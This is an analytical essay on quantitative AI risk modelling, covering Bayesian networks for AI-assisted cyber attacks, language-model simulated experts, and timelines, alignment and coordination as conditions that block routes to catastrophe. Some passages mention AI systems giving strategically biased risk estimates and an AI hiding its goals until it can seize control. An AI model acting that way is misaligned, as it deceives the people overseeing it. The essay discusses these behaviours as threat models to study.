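The figures for a world without useful AI come from crime statistics, security companies' reports and past cases, and a cybersecurity expert reviewed each model. Estimating the effect of AI took more guesswork. Murray and colleagues approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to estimate it for one scenario, ransomware against small firms. Each expert estimated ten factors at five levels of AI ability, giving a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence in that range. They then discussed their answers and gave a second set.

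For the other eight scenarios, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 played five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. A human expert checked its answers for implausible values. In the scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the human ones on average. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. The human experts expected AI to increase total damage by much more than the simulated experts did, in some cases over ten times as much.

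Some answers were inconsistent. The simulated experts sometimes estimated a smaller effect for a more capable AI, although they had been told that it could do everything a less capable one could. One human expert gave a figure three times lower than the value without AI, apparently by overlooking that value.

The simulation combines the answers by picking one expert at random, drawing a value for every factor from that expert's estimates, and repeating the process many times. An expert who expects many attackers may also expect them to succeed often, and drawing from one expert at a time preserves that pattern. The MTAIR team's model of Carlsmith's argument loses such patterns because it draws each premise independently.

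The five simulated experts, however, all come from the same language model. If its estimates of what criminals can do with AI are consistently too low, the results for eight scenarios could be too low for the same reason, and adding more simulated experts would not correct this.

### What the models estimate

Murray and colleagues compare expected damage in nine scenarios under three conditions: no useful AI, AI as capable as the best systems in October 2025, and AI that can complete even the hardest tasks they selected from the tests. With AI at the October 2025 level, expected damage rises in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all for invoice fraud. It is significantly higher still with the more capable AI. No single factor explains most of the increase across all the scenarios.

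Expected damage from espionage and from ransomware against large firms is lower with AI than without it. The simulated experts argued that current AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, and small decreases in several factors multiply into a large overall decrease. But they also gave narrower ranges than the original figures, leaving out some of the very high values that had raised the average. The decrease is therefore weak evidence that AI makes these attacks less harmful.

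The simulated experts' answers give these ranges for the annual damage from ransomware against small firms:

| AI available to attackers | 5th percentile | Most likely value | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best systems of October 2025 | $9 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
| Able to complete the hardest selected tasks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The $102 million estimate without AI is a product of best guesses, while the first row's most likely value is the peak of a simulated distribution whose average is much higher. Because the two figures were calculated differently, the fact that they almost match doesn't mean that AI has no effect.

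These ranges show uncertainty about average annual damage, not how much damage would vary from year to year. A $100 million average could come from a hundred $1 million attacks every year, or from one $10 billion attack every hundred years. Murray and colleagues say decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that damage exceeds a given amount, and that rare, extreme losses need separate modelling. They advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

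### Which conditions the nine models share

The nine networks have no arrows between them, although they depend on many of the same conditions.

| Condition | Treatment in the nine models |
|---|---|
| AI ability | The same two tests and levels of ability in every scenario |
| Attackers' resources | Part of each scenario's definition, with a separate estimate of the number of attackers |
| Defences | Part of each target's description, with no response to AI-assisted attacks |
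| Safeguards on AI | Assumed not to stop attackers in any scenario |

Murray and colleagues say that robust safeguards would eliminate the harm from an AI model, and they suggest adding a factor for the chance that attackers get around them. If so, safeguards that always worked would block every route to the harm AI adds, but criminals could still attack without AI.

The new factor should therefore apply only to the added harm. Suppose AI would raise expected losses from $100 million to $300 million, and attackers have a 40 percent chance of getting around the safeguards. Expected losses would then be $100 million + 0.4 × $200 million, or $180 million. Multiplying the whole $300 million by 0.4 would give $120 million, as though attackers who could not use AI would do no damage.

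Murray and colleagues removed very similar scenarios from their list, but some of the remaining ones are still connected. In one scenario, criminals steal passwords and sell them to others, who may use them in ransomware attacks. The model includes a rough estimate of this later damage, and they suggest linking it to a ransomware model in future. Their existing ransomware scenarios start with a flaw in a public web application, so the losses do not strictly overlap. But if someone broadened those scenarios to include stolen passwords, adding the results would count the same losses twice.

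Murray and colleagues do not publish a total for the nine scenarios. They recognise that someone deciding whether to release an AI system would want to know its effect on all cyber risk, but say that covering much more of that risk accurately would require many more models.

### Adding losses and combining probabilities

If the scenarios don't overlap and all assume the same level of AI ability, their expected losses can be added even if the attacks are strongly correlated, because the expected value of a sum always equals the sum of the expected values. But the chance of at least one severe attack and the spread of total losses both depend on how often the attacks happen together.

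For example, suppose each of nine kinds of attack has a 10 percent chance per year of causing a $1 billion loss. The expected annual loss is $100 million for each kind, or $900 million altogether. The next table compares three ways the attacks might be related. In the middle row, a shared condition has a 20 percent chance of holding. When it holds, each attack has an independent 50 percent chance of happening, and otherwise none can happen. The last column gives the standard deviation, a measure of spread.

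| | Expected total | At least one attack | Losses of $5 billion or more | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attacks | $0.9 billion | 61% | 0.09% | $0.9 billion |
| Shared condition | $0.9 billion | 20% | 10% | $1.9 billion |
| Attacks always coincide | $0.9 billion | 10% | 10% | $2.7 billion |

An insurer that knew only the nine expected losses could set an average premium but could not tell how much to keep in reserve. With the shared condition, most years pass without an attack, but the chance of losing at least $5 billion is over a hundred times higher than if the attacks were independent. As described earlier, a shared parent concentrates bad outcomes in fewer possible futures.

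### One network for a risk threshold

Separate models are also a poor basis for a rule about the combined chance of harm. Most of the thresholds that AI companies publish for dangerous cyber capabilities describe what an AI can do. For example, Jackson and colleagues list one from the AI company Magic that covers AI that makes it at least ten times cheaper for a malicious expert to discover unknown software flaws or break critical infrastructure. Meta's thresholds start from outcomes, such as widespread economic damage from automated scams. Neither Magic's threshold nor Meta's specify how likely the harm is.

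In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson and colleagues propose using a Bayesian network to estimate when the risk becomes intolerable. The network would include defences as well as AI capabilities, and crossing a threshold could trigger an audit or a pause in deployment. They illustrate the method with phishing but do not propose a definitive threshold.

In such a network, evidence about one capability could change the probabilities of several kinds of attack. Suppose a new AI has a 30 percent chance of having a dangerous capability. If it does, each of two kinds of attack has an independent 20 percent chance of causing severe harm; if it does not, each has an independent 5 percent chance. The chance that at least one kind of attack causes severe harm is then 17.6 percent.

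The AI then passes a test that it would be four times as likely to pass with the capability as without it. This raises the probability that it has the capability to 63 percent, the probability of each attack from 9.5 to 14.5 percent, and the probability of at least one attack to 26.3 percent. A regulator with a threshold of 20 percent for any severe harm would now act, though neither attack reaches 20 percent by itself.

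Entering the same test score in SaferAI's nine networks would update each network's expected loss but would not give this combined probability. The attacks might still share other causes, such as a flaw in widely used software. Murray and colleagues also say their networks do not support some queries that a complete Bayesian network would, such as the probability that one step succeeds given that another has.

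A single large network has difficulty representing how attackers and defenders repeatedly respond to each other, because a standard Bayesian network cannot contain loops. Its probability tables can also become unmanageable. A yes-or-no node with ten yes-or-no parents needs 1,024 probabilities unless the modeller simplifies the relationship, and there would be little evidence for most of them.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (April 2025), by Wisakanto and colleagues, offers a way to look for connections before building such a network. As Jackson and colleagues describe it in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, assessors examine an AI's capabilities, its knowledge, what its tools and surroundings allow it to do, and the areas of society it could affect. They ask how these interact and whether any could be a bottleneck, then trace pathways forwards from the AI and backwards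 from the harm. For example, two seemingly unrelated harms might lead back to the same capability.

The method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) multiplies three probabilities for each scenario: that a capability exists, that someone misuses it, and that the misuse causes harm. If several scenarios need the same capability, its absence prevents all of them.

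### What the 2026 workshop recommended

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* draws on a workshop of 22 experts. Many current models assume that their inputs are independent, but Jackson and colleagues say this is rarely justified. For example, an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping malware avoid detection. Ten inputs form 45 pairs, so estimating every correlation would take a lot of work. Adding a shared parent node can reduce that work. If ten yes-or-no inputs depend on one yes-or-no parent and are otherwise independent, the model needs only 21 probabilities.

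The participants increasingly agreed that the field would need several models. A model built to test a threshold may not be the best one for comparing safeguards. Comparing models with different structures, as climate scientists do, can also show which assumptions matter most. Two models might give different estimates of annual damage but still rank three safeguards in the same order, which could be enough to choose among the safeguards.

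Agreement between models is stronger evidence if they do not share mistakes. Pilditch took some inputs from Carlsmith, so similar results from their models would provide less support than similar results from two models with independent inputs. Averaging several models' estimates can also hide an omission they share. If every model leaves out some dangers but is otherwise correct, each estimate is a lower bound on the total risk, and the highest is more informative than the average.

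Jackson and colleagues say that many current methods may give only lower bounds on risk because they cover a small part of the possible risks. Safety assurance usually needs an upper bound. A shared defeater can provide one, but only if it also blocks the dangers the modeller has left out.

The participants also wanted modellers to record the assumptions, evidence and confidence behind each number. Modellers could then review the affected numbers when a new attack or a much more capable AI appeared, without waiting for a scheduled update. AMTAIR had no such record, which made it hard to tell Carlsmith's estimates from the language model's. These records could also help modellers notice when two nodes with different names represent the same condition.

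Few people know enough about both AI and the relevant kind of attack to estimate these probabilities. Skilled general forecasters might help, but the participants were unsure whether such forecasters could judge highly technical questions. Simulated experts are cheaper, but they are AI systems of the kind whose risks they are estimating. Jackson and colleagues warn that more capable systems might give biased answers, perhaps strategically. Even if the simulated answers matched those of human experts, they could be inaccurate, because the human estimates are also uncertain.

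Researchers can test parts of these models, although there is no record of AI catastrophes to check them against. For example, a randomized trial could measure how much access to an AI helps novice hackers, and researchers could compare the result with the model's estimate. Researchers can also vary the inputs to see how much the results change. But unless they also vary the inputs set to zero, they will not test whether a supposed shared defeater blocks every attack.

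### From cyber losses to existential catastrophe

Some of these methods would also improve models of existential catastrophe. A modeller can hold a shared condition, such as AI ability, fixed before multiplying the probabilities of the steps that depend on it. Sampling each expert's answers as a set preserves the correlations between them. Trials can test individual steps, such as whether people notice when an AI deceives them, even if nobody can test the whole route.

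Expected losses from cyber attacks can be added because two ransomware attacks can cost twice as much as one, but this method does not carry over to existential risk because humanity can become extinct only once. If nine routes to extinction each have a 10 percent probability, the total probability of extinction is 90 percent only if no two routes ever occur together. With the shared condition in the earlier example, it would be 20 percent. The modeller therefore has to know how the routes are related to calculate the total.

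The evidence for a model of human extinction by AI is also much weaker, because there are no payments or past cases to check it against. Murray and colleagues could check their ransomware model against actual payments. Its ten groups would collect about $20 million a year in ransoms. Scaled up to the roughly 3,000 people who might be involved in similar crime, that is about $600 million, reasonably close to one published estimate of $813 million for all ransom payments in 2024.

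SaferAI's method also starts with the harm expected without AI and estimates how much AI increases it. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this does not work for a completely new kind of attack, whose starting frequency is zero. Multiplying zero by any factor still gives zero. A takeover by misaligned AI has the same problem, so a modeller has to estimate its probability directly.

A period without disasters can sometimes put an upper bound on their frequency. Murray, Barrett and colleagues note that the lack of biological attacks in recent years limits how frequent such attacks could have been. But the absence of AI takeovers before any AI was capable of one is little evidence of how likely a takeover would be afterwards.

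They intend their method to cover loss of control as well as cyber attacks, but do not claim that it works for diffuse harms that build up across society. It may therefore suit a sudden AI takeover better than the gradual loss of control in the MTAIR map. In the gradual case, many small changes could add up to a catastrophe without any one event that a modeller could count as an attack.

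## Timelines, alignment difficulty and coordination compared as blocking conditions

The six models treat timelines, alignment difficulty and coordination differently, and some have no node for one of them. Each cell in the table gives a safe state of the condition, then what that state would block in the model.

| Model | Timelines | Alignment difficulty | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASI-PATH | Nobody builds a seed AI: blocks every route | The AI has safe goals: blocks every route | Review boards stop every dangerous project: blocks every route |
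| MTAIR map | HLMI never arrives: blocks every route | HLMI is aligned: blocks takeover by an AI with its own goals, Slow-rolling Catastrophe and Correlated Automation Failure; leaves human misuse and Extreme Moloch open | Nobody races to build HLMI: changes the odds of several routes but blocks none |
| MTAIR team's model of Carlsmith's argument | APS systems are not feasible by 2070: blocks the only route until then | Aligned systems are not much harder to build: blocks the only route | No separate premise |
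| Pilditch's network | No viable design or no feasible build: blocks the only route | The AGI's goals are not misaligned: blocks the only route | Nobody has an incentive to build or deploy the AGI: makes the route less likely |
| AMTAIR's network for Carlsmith's report | No APS systems: should block every pathway, as in Carlsmith's argument | A cluster of factors with no single blocking state | Weak incentives: make deployment less likely |
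| SaferAI's cyber networks | AI gives attackers no useful help: blocks the harm that AI adds; leaves ordinary attacks open | No node, because the danger comes from human attackers | No node |

Of the three conditions, the absence of advanced AI blocks the most routes to catastrophe. Safe goals block every route in ASI-PATH and Pilditch's network, but only because those models are limited to catastrophes caused by an AI with dangerous goals. In the MTAIR map, which covers more kinds of catastrophe, alignment blocks only some routes. Coordination rarely has its own node and is mostly represented through factors it would change, such as races and incentives.

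### Timelines: a bound with a date

The absence of advanced AI blocks catastrophe only while it lasts. If advanced AI has a 40 percent chance of arriving by 2050, catastrophes that need it have at most a 40 percent chance of happening by 2050, but they could still happen in 2060. For any date T,

P(catastrophe by T) ≤ P(advanced AI arrives by T)

and the right-hand side can only stay the same or rise as T gets later.

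The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting events) from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that AGI will exist before 2100. Assuming it will, the median forecast for its arrival was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Multiplying these chances by 80 percent gives rough upper bounds on the chance of a catastrophe that needs AGI, which are 20 percent by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065.

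| Catastrophe by | Upper bound |
|---|---|
| 2039 | 20% |
| 2050 | 40% |
| 2065 | 60% |
| 2100 | 80% |

They are rough because the product of two median answers is not necessarily the median of each expert's own product.

The survey also defined AGI narrowly. The system must be commercially available, outperform 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation on most of their tasks, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. Most of the panel must also agree that it exists. A dangerous system would not meet this definition if a company kept it for its own use, or if it cost ten times as much as human labour. If such systems had a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2050 in the futures where the panel had not recognised AGI by then, the 2050 bound would rise from 40 to 46 percent.

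Other definitions give very different dates. The Hungarian article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026) describes a survey of 1,580 AI researchers that the research group AI Impacts conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The researchers gave a 50 percent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. They gave the same chance that machines could automate every occupation by 2098. AI Impacts could not fully explain the 56-year gap, although differences in wording and definitions may account for some of it.

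The relevant date depends on the route. An AI that takes over by inventing weapons might need to be better than people at research, but it would not need to have replaced workers in every occupation. A gradual loss of control in which people lose all economic influence might require much wider automation. If a model includes both routes, the upper bound has to come from the less demanding milestone, because one route would be open even if AI had not reached the other milestone.

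The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses milestones that focus on AI research. An automated coder is an AI that a leading AI company would keep over all its human software engineers. A company with a superhuman AI researcher would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. A top-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as the best human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks.

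In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave median dates for an automated coder of mid-2028 for Daniel Kokotajlo and mid-2030 for Eli Lifland. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) explains that the group greatly shortened its timelines in November, mainly because of a report by METR, a research nonprofit that measures AI abilities. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past and attributed perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration to AI itself. Even the most aggressive of the group's earlier forecasts had put the chance of such a large AI-driven acceleration by that date at less than 4 percent.

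Lifland and colleagues extrapolated from the new evidence in several ways. One, based on Anthropic employees' estimates of how much AI helps them, pointed to a superhuman AI researcher in mid-2028. Their main model, restricted to simulations that matched their reading of METR's estimate, gave a median of February 2027. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed that timelines should be shorter but worried that some people were overreacting. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent.

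| Milestone | Forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 (Brendan Halstead, August 2026) | AI Futures Project |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | Lifland and colleagues |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Below 50% in 2027 | Zvi |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 | Lifland and colleagues |
| AGI, as recognised by most of the panel | About 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 | Forecasting Research Institute |
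| Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 50% by 2042 | Portfolio |
| Machines can automate every occupation | 50% by 2098 | Portfolio |

Differing definitions account for only some of these differences. A top-expert-dominating AI must be better at most tasks than the AGI in the panel's question, yet Lifland and colleagues give it at least a 35 percent chance of arriving before 2028. Multiplying the median expert's answers gives AGI only about a 20 percent chance by 2039. The panel answered before METR's report came out, so some members may have changed their minds since.

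The AI Futures Project explained in August that it was now forecasting what would happen if AI progressed as fast as was technically feasible, so its forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. An upper bound based on them has to account for coordination separately. For example, if a top-expert-dominating AI has a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2028 without a slowdown, and there is a 30 percent chance of a slowdown that would prevent it, the upper bound for routes that need such an AI before 2028 is 0.7 × 50 percent, or 35 percent. The panel's question did not assume the absence of a slowdown, so panelists who expected a ban should already have lowered their estimates. Multiplying their answers by the chance of avoiding a ban would count the possibility of a ban twice.

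Expert forecasts may give bounds that are too low. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. In April and May, the groups on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to complete software tasks of 3 to 4 hours with 80 percent reliability. A model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on METR's test before the survey closed. Eighteen months of underestimates are a reason to check how the upper bound changes with earlier dates, although they do not show that forecasts for 2050 are wrong by a similar amount.

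### Alignment difficulty: a method and its use

Solving alignment would block fewer routes than the absence of advanced AI would. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, the failure-mode analysis from October 2026, argues that different routes need different combinations of properties. An AI that caused a catastrophe on its own would need great ability, autonomy, access to outside systems and the capacity to keep operating. People can misuse a system even if it has little autonomy and works as its designers intended. Organisational failures may depend more on who decides to deploy AI and what incentives they have.

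*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* gives no probabilities and warns that its list of properties is not a universal checklist. It adds that blocking an essential step lowers the risk from that route, but that assessing the overall risk requires checking the alternative routes too. The MTAIR map shows that alignment leaves some of those routes open.

*Alignment is not all you need* describes dangers that would remain if alignment were solved. The first group to have advanced AI could gain permanent military, economic or political dominance. If AI produced all of a society's wealth, ordinary people would have nothing to bargain with and would depend on the goodwill of whoever controlled the machines. Better alignment could make some of these dangers worse, since an obedient AI is more useful to someone who wants to dominate others. In the toy calculation for the MTAIR map, solving alignment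 lowers the total chance of catastrophe, but it raises the chance of catastrophic human misuse from 6 to 10 percent once someone has a decisive strategic advantage.

The share of routes that alignment blocks also depends on which outcomes count as catastrophic. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes an outcome in which people permanently lose their influence over civilisation but remain alive and prosperous. People could reach it by gradually handing over decisions to AI systems that do what each user asks. Delegation does not make this outcome inevitable, because people might keep the ability to overrule or replace the systems. A modeller who counts only extinction excludes this outcome, and alignment may then block a larger share of the remaining routes.

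Misaligned AI could still cause a catastrophe after someone has solved alignment, unless developers use the solution. *Nearcast-based deployment problem analysis* (Karnofsky, 2022) separates the alignment problem, which is how to build AI that performs as intended, from the deployment problem. The deployment problem is how and when to build and deploy powerful AI when developers are unsure how safe it is and how close their rivals are to deploying their own.

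Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that researchers find a reliable alignment method in time. If they do, each of five developers has an independent 90 percent chance of using it properly. The chance that all five do so is then 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, so the chance that the method exists and everyone uses it properly is only 35 percent. If one careless developer could cause a catastrophe, the upper bound on the probability of a catastrophe from misaligned AI is 65 percent. A modeller who treated the existence of the method as the blocking condition would wrongly put the bound at 40 percent.

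The number of developers matters less if they make the same choice about using the method. If all five always did, the bound would be 46 percent. A method that was easy to apply and that everyone could check would probably make their choices more alike and lead more of them to use it. "Easy alignment" can therefore mean either that researchers can find a method quickly or that even a developer in a hurry can apply it. The second meaning comes closer to blocking every route that involves misaligned AI.

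### Coordination: what an agreement would have to achieve

To block every route, coordination would have to cover everyone able to build or use dangerous AI, including secret government projects. It would also have to last as computing became cheaper and new developers caught up. Rules against deploying misaligned systems would not be enough, because people could still misuse aligned ones or hand over too many decisions to them.

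A worldwide ban on building advanced AI could block every route by preventing advanced AI from arriving, so it would be a parent of the timelines node. A modeller who assigned separate probabilities to the ban and to non-arrival, then multiplied their chances of failing, would count the same protection twice. Weaker agreements, such as a promise to test new systems, would work through alignment and deployment decisions instead and would leave other routes open.

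A ban can also collapse. If the chance of that is 2 percent each year, the ban has a 60 percent chance of lasting 25 years and a 36 percent chance of lasting 50. Governments would also need a way to detect violations. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that access to AI companies for organisations like METR still depends on company policy. METR had four researchers inside Anthropic for 11 weeks, but Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from their report because it considered that evidence proprietary. An international ban could hardly rely on inspections if the inspected company decided what other governments could see.

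*Three pillars for avoiding AGI catastrophe* is a forum post loosely inspired by a conversation with Nate Soares. Its pillars are technical alignment, safety-conscious decisions about deployment, and coordination between those who could deploy AGI. The MTAIR team proposed using this structure for a model in which disaster is the default. The post assumes that deploying an unaligned AGI would almost certainly kill everyone.

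The post's summary presents the problem as succeeding at three difficult tasks, or pillars, at once. If each pillar were strictly necessary, failure at any one would lead to catastrophe, but the post's details allow success on one to partly make up for weakness on another. As an illustration, the post supposes that survival requires 100 points in total, which could come almost equally from all three pillars or mostly from one, with a minimum still needed on each.

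These two readings give very different results. Suppose each pillar independently has a 20 percent chance of strong success, a 50 percent chance of partial success and a 30 percent chance of failure. If survival requires at least partial success on all three, its probability is 0.7³, or 34.3 percent. If one strong success is also enough by itself, people survive unless no pillar is strong and at least one fails. The chance that no pillar is strong is 0.8³, or 51.2 percent, which includes a 0.5³, or 12.5 percent, chance that all three are partial. Subtracting the second from the first gives a 38.7 percent chance that people don't survive, so the probability of survival is 61.3 percent.

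On the stricter reading, the probability of catastrophe is at least 30 percent, because each pillar has a 30 percent chance of failing. On the more flexible reading, strong success on any pillar is a shared defeater, and the probability of catastrophe is at most 51.2 percent. The post warns against simply multiplying the pillars' probabilities, because a more competent world would probably do better on all of them.

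The post's scenarios support the flexible reading. In one, researchers find a complete and easily adapted solution to alignment, and developers use it despite intense competition and poor leadership. In another, hardly anyone does the right technical research, and the United States and China fail to reach an agreement, but both governments understand the danger and neither deploys its AGI. After 50 years, people learn to create digital copies of human minds, and the copies solve alignment.

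Restraint may not be enough. In a less fortunate scenario, the American government keeps control of competing projects and refuses to deploy AGI for several years, but public pressure grows. After a decade, the leader of the laboratory decides that the latest system is probably safe, and everyone dies. Restraint can replace alignment for as long as it lasts, but without an eventual solution to alignment, it would have to last forever. The claim that every pillar is necessary is therefore much stronger for a whole century than for the next ten years.

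Even success on all three pillars would leave some routes open. The post treats a large lead by one laboratory as partial success on coordination, because that laboratory would be under less pressure to deploy an unsafe system. But a large enough lead would give the laboratory a decisive strategic advantage (DSA), which its leaders could misuse. The post leaves for later work the question of whether deploying aligned AGI should count as total success.

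### How the conditions affect one another

Short timelines leave less time for alignment research, persuading governments of the danger, and setting up institutions. But *Three pillars for avoiding AGI catastrophe* points out that if AGI arrives in 10 years instead of 50, there will probably be fewer developers to persuade, which could make coordination easier. Having more developers would make agreement harder but might speed up technical research.

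*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes a similar race between AI and the means of controlling it. It defines a capability-control gap,

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

where C_AI is the capability of AI at time t and C_control is the ability of developers, governments and other institutions to prevent harm. Rapid progress widens the gap unless control improves just as quickly. Since nobody has a common scale for the two quantities, a modeller cannot put a number on the gap, and a widening gap does not prove that existing safeguards have become inadequate. But the comparison shows why an arrival date alone is not enough. An early date is less dangerous if alignment research and regulation have also advanced quickly.

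Visible danger could link alignment and coordination in the opposite way, since governments may be more willing to restrict early systems if everyone can see them misbehave. Pilditch's incentive node includes a version of this effect. Better tools for understanding AI could help with both conditions by making misalignment easier to correct and giving governments clear evidence to act on.

The next table shows how these relationships affect the chance that both conditions fail. In every row, alignment fails 60 percent of the time and coordination 70 percent.

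| Relationship | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|
| The two failures are independent | 42% |
| Short timelines make both failures more likely | 46% |
| Hard alignment makes coordination more likely | 36% |

In the middle row, short and long timelines are equally likely. If timelines are short, alignment fails 80 percent of the time and coordination 90 percent. If they are long, alignment fails 40 percent of the time and coordination 50 percent. In the last row, alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy. If it is hard, alignment fails 90 percent of the time and coordination 50 percent. If it is easy, alignment fails 30 percent of the time and coordination 90 percent. If success at either alignment or coordination would block the routes that need misaligned AI, these results are upper bounds for those routes. Misuse and destructive competition would need a separate calculation.

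Both relationships could operate at once. After shortening their timelines, Lifland and colleagues called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. A forecast that leaves little time for coordination may encourage people to coordinate, and if they succeed, AI will arrive later than forecast. But the last row assumes that people can see when alignment is hard. If an AI could hide its goals until it was powerful enough to seize control, people might get no warning that alignment was hard, and the result would be closer to 42 percent.

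### When the defeater is as disputed as the total

An upper bound may seem of little use if people disagree about the defeater's probability as much as about the total. Estimates of the total vary enormously. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts the AI researcher Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99 percent, with Yann LeCun, who puts it at practically zero. The timelines in the earlier table also range over decades, and there is no record of past AGI projects from which to calculate the right answer.

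Timeline forecasts are not very stable either, so anyone who distrusts AI researchers' estimates of total risk has reason to distrust their dates as well. Portfolio reports that researchers in the 2016 survey expected a 50 percent chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2061, while those in the latest survey expected it by 2042. Their median estimate for human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power doubled from 5 to 10 percent between the 2023 and 2024 surveys, and the 2024 average was 18.3 percent.

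The objection is a good reason not to present 1 − q as a fact about the world when q is one person's guess, since different forecasters will have different upper bounds. The inequality is still useful for checking whether one person's beliefs are consistent. Someone who gives advanced AI a 20 percent chance by 2039 cannot consistently give catastrophes that require it a 30 percent chance by the same date. The bound becomes weaker over longer periods, and the panel's 80 percent figure for 2100 would be inconsistent with only the most pessimistic forecasts.

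A network can also show where two people disagree even when their estimates of the total risk match. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 20 percent chance of arriving by 2050 and a 50 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by then if it does. Another is certain that AGI will arrive by 2050 but gives it a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Both estimate the total risk at 10 percent. If AGI arrived tomorrow, the first forecaster's estimate would rise to 50 percent, and the second's would not change. They would also disagree about whether delaying AGI or making it safer would reduce the risk more.

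Field's survey supports the idea that experts disagree about specific conditions. It asked 111 AI researchers, engineers and graduate students how far they agreed with nine statements:

| Statement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% |
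| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% |

These five statements are about either timelines or the difficulty of aligning and controlling AI. None of the nine statements is about coordination, so the survey does not measure how much experts disagree about it. The survey also had a 10 percent response rate, and only about ten of the respondents were AI safety researchers, so that group's averages could easily have been different with another sample.

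Field found that the answers clustered around two views, one of AI as a controllable tool and the other of AI as an uncontrollable agent. Respondents who thought future AIs would have no goals of their own also tended to think that people could always turn them off and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. The survey doesn't show whether respondents based their view of the risk on their beliefs about AI or chose those beliefs to fit a view they already held.

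This weakens the reply, because agreement about one node may do little to settle the dispute. Suppose a sceptic gives AGI a 20 percent chance of arriving and a 10 percent chance of causing catastrophe if it does, for a total of 2 percent. A more worried person says 90 and 60 percent, for a total of 54 percent. Accepting only the worried person's timeline would raise the sceptic's total to 9 percent, and accepting only their view of the danger would raise it to 12 percent. The network still helps by showing that they need to discuss both questions, and that evidence about timelines alone would leave most of the difference between them.

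*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that, across all its questions, differences between experts accounted for roughly half of the variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the rest. Even if experts settled all their differences, they could therefore still give a wide range for when AGI will arrive, and for the upper bound that depends on it.

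Some nodes are easier to settle than others. If no superhuman AI researcher exists by the end of 2027, forecasters will know either that Lifland and colleagues' central forecast was too early or that a deliberate slowdown prevented one from being built. They may learn much less about whether alignment would have succeeded. Even on timelines, the evidence that matters is not always available. Mother Jones reports that a sceptic of an intelligence explosion and METR's Ajeya Cotra both thought the public evidence was inadequate, because Anthropic had redacted so much of the data that might have helped them decide.
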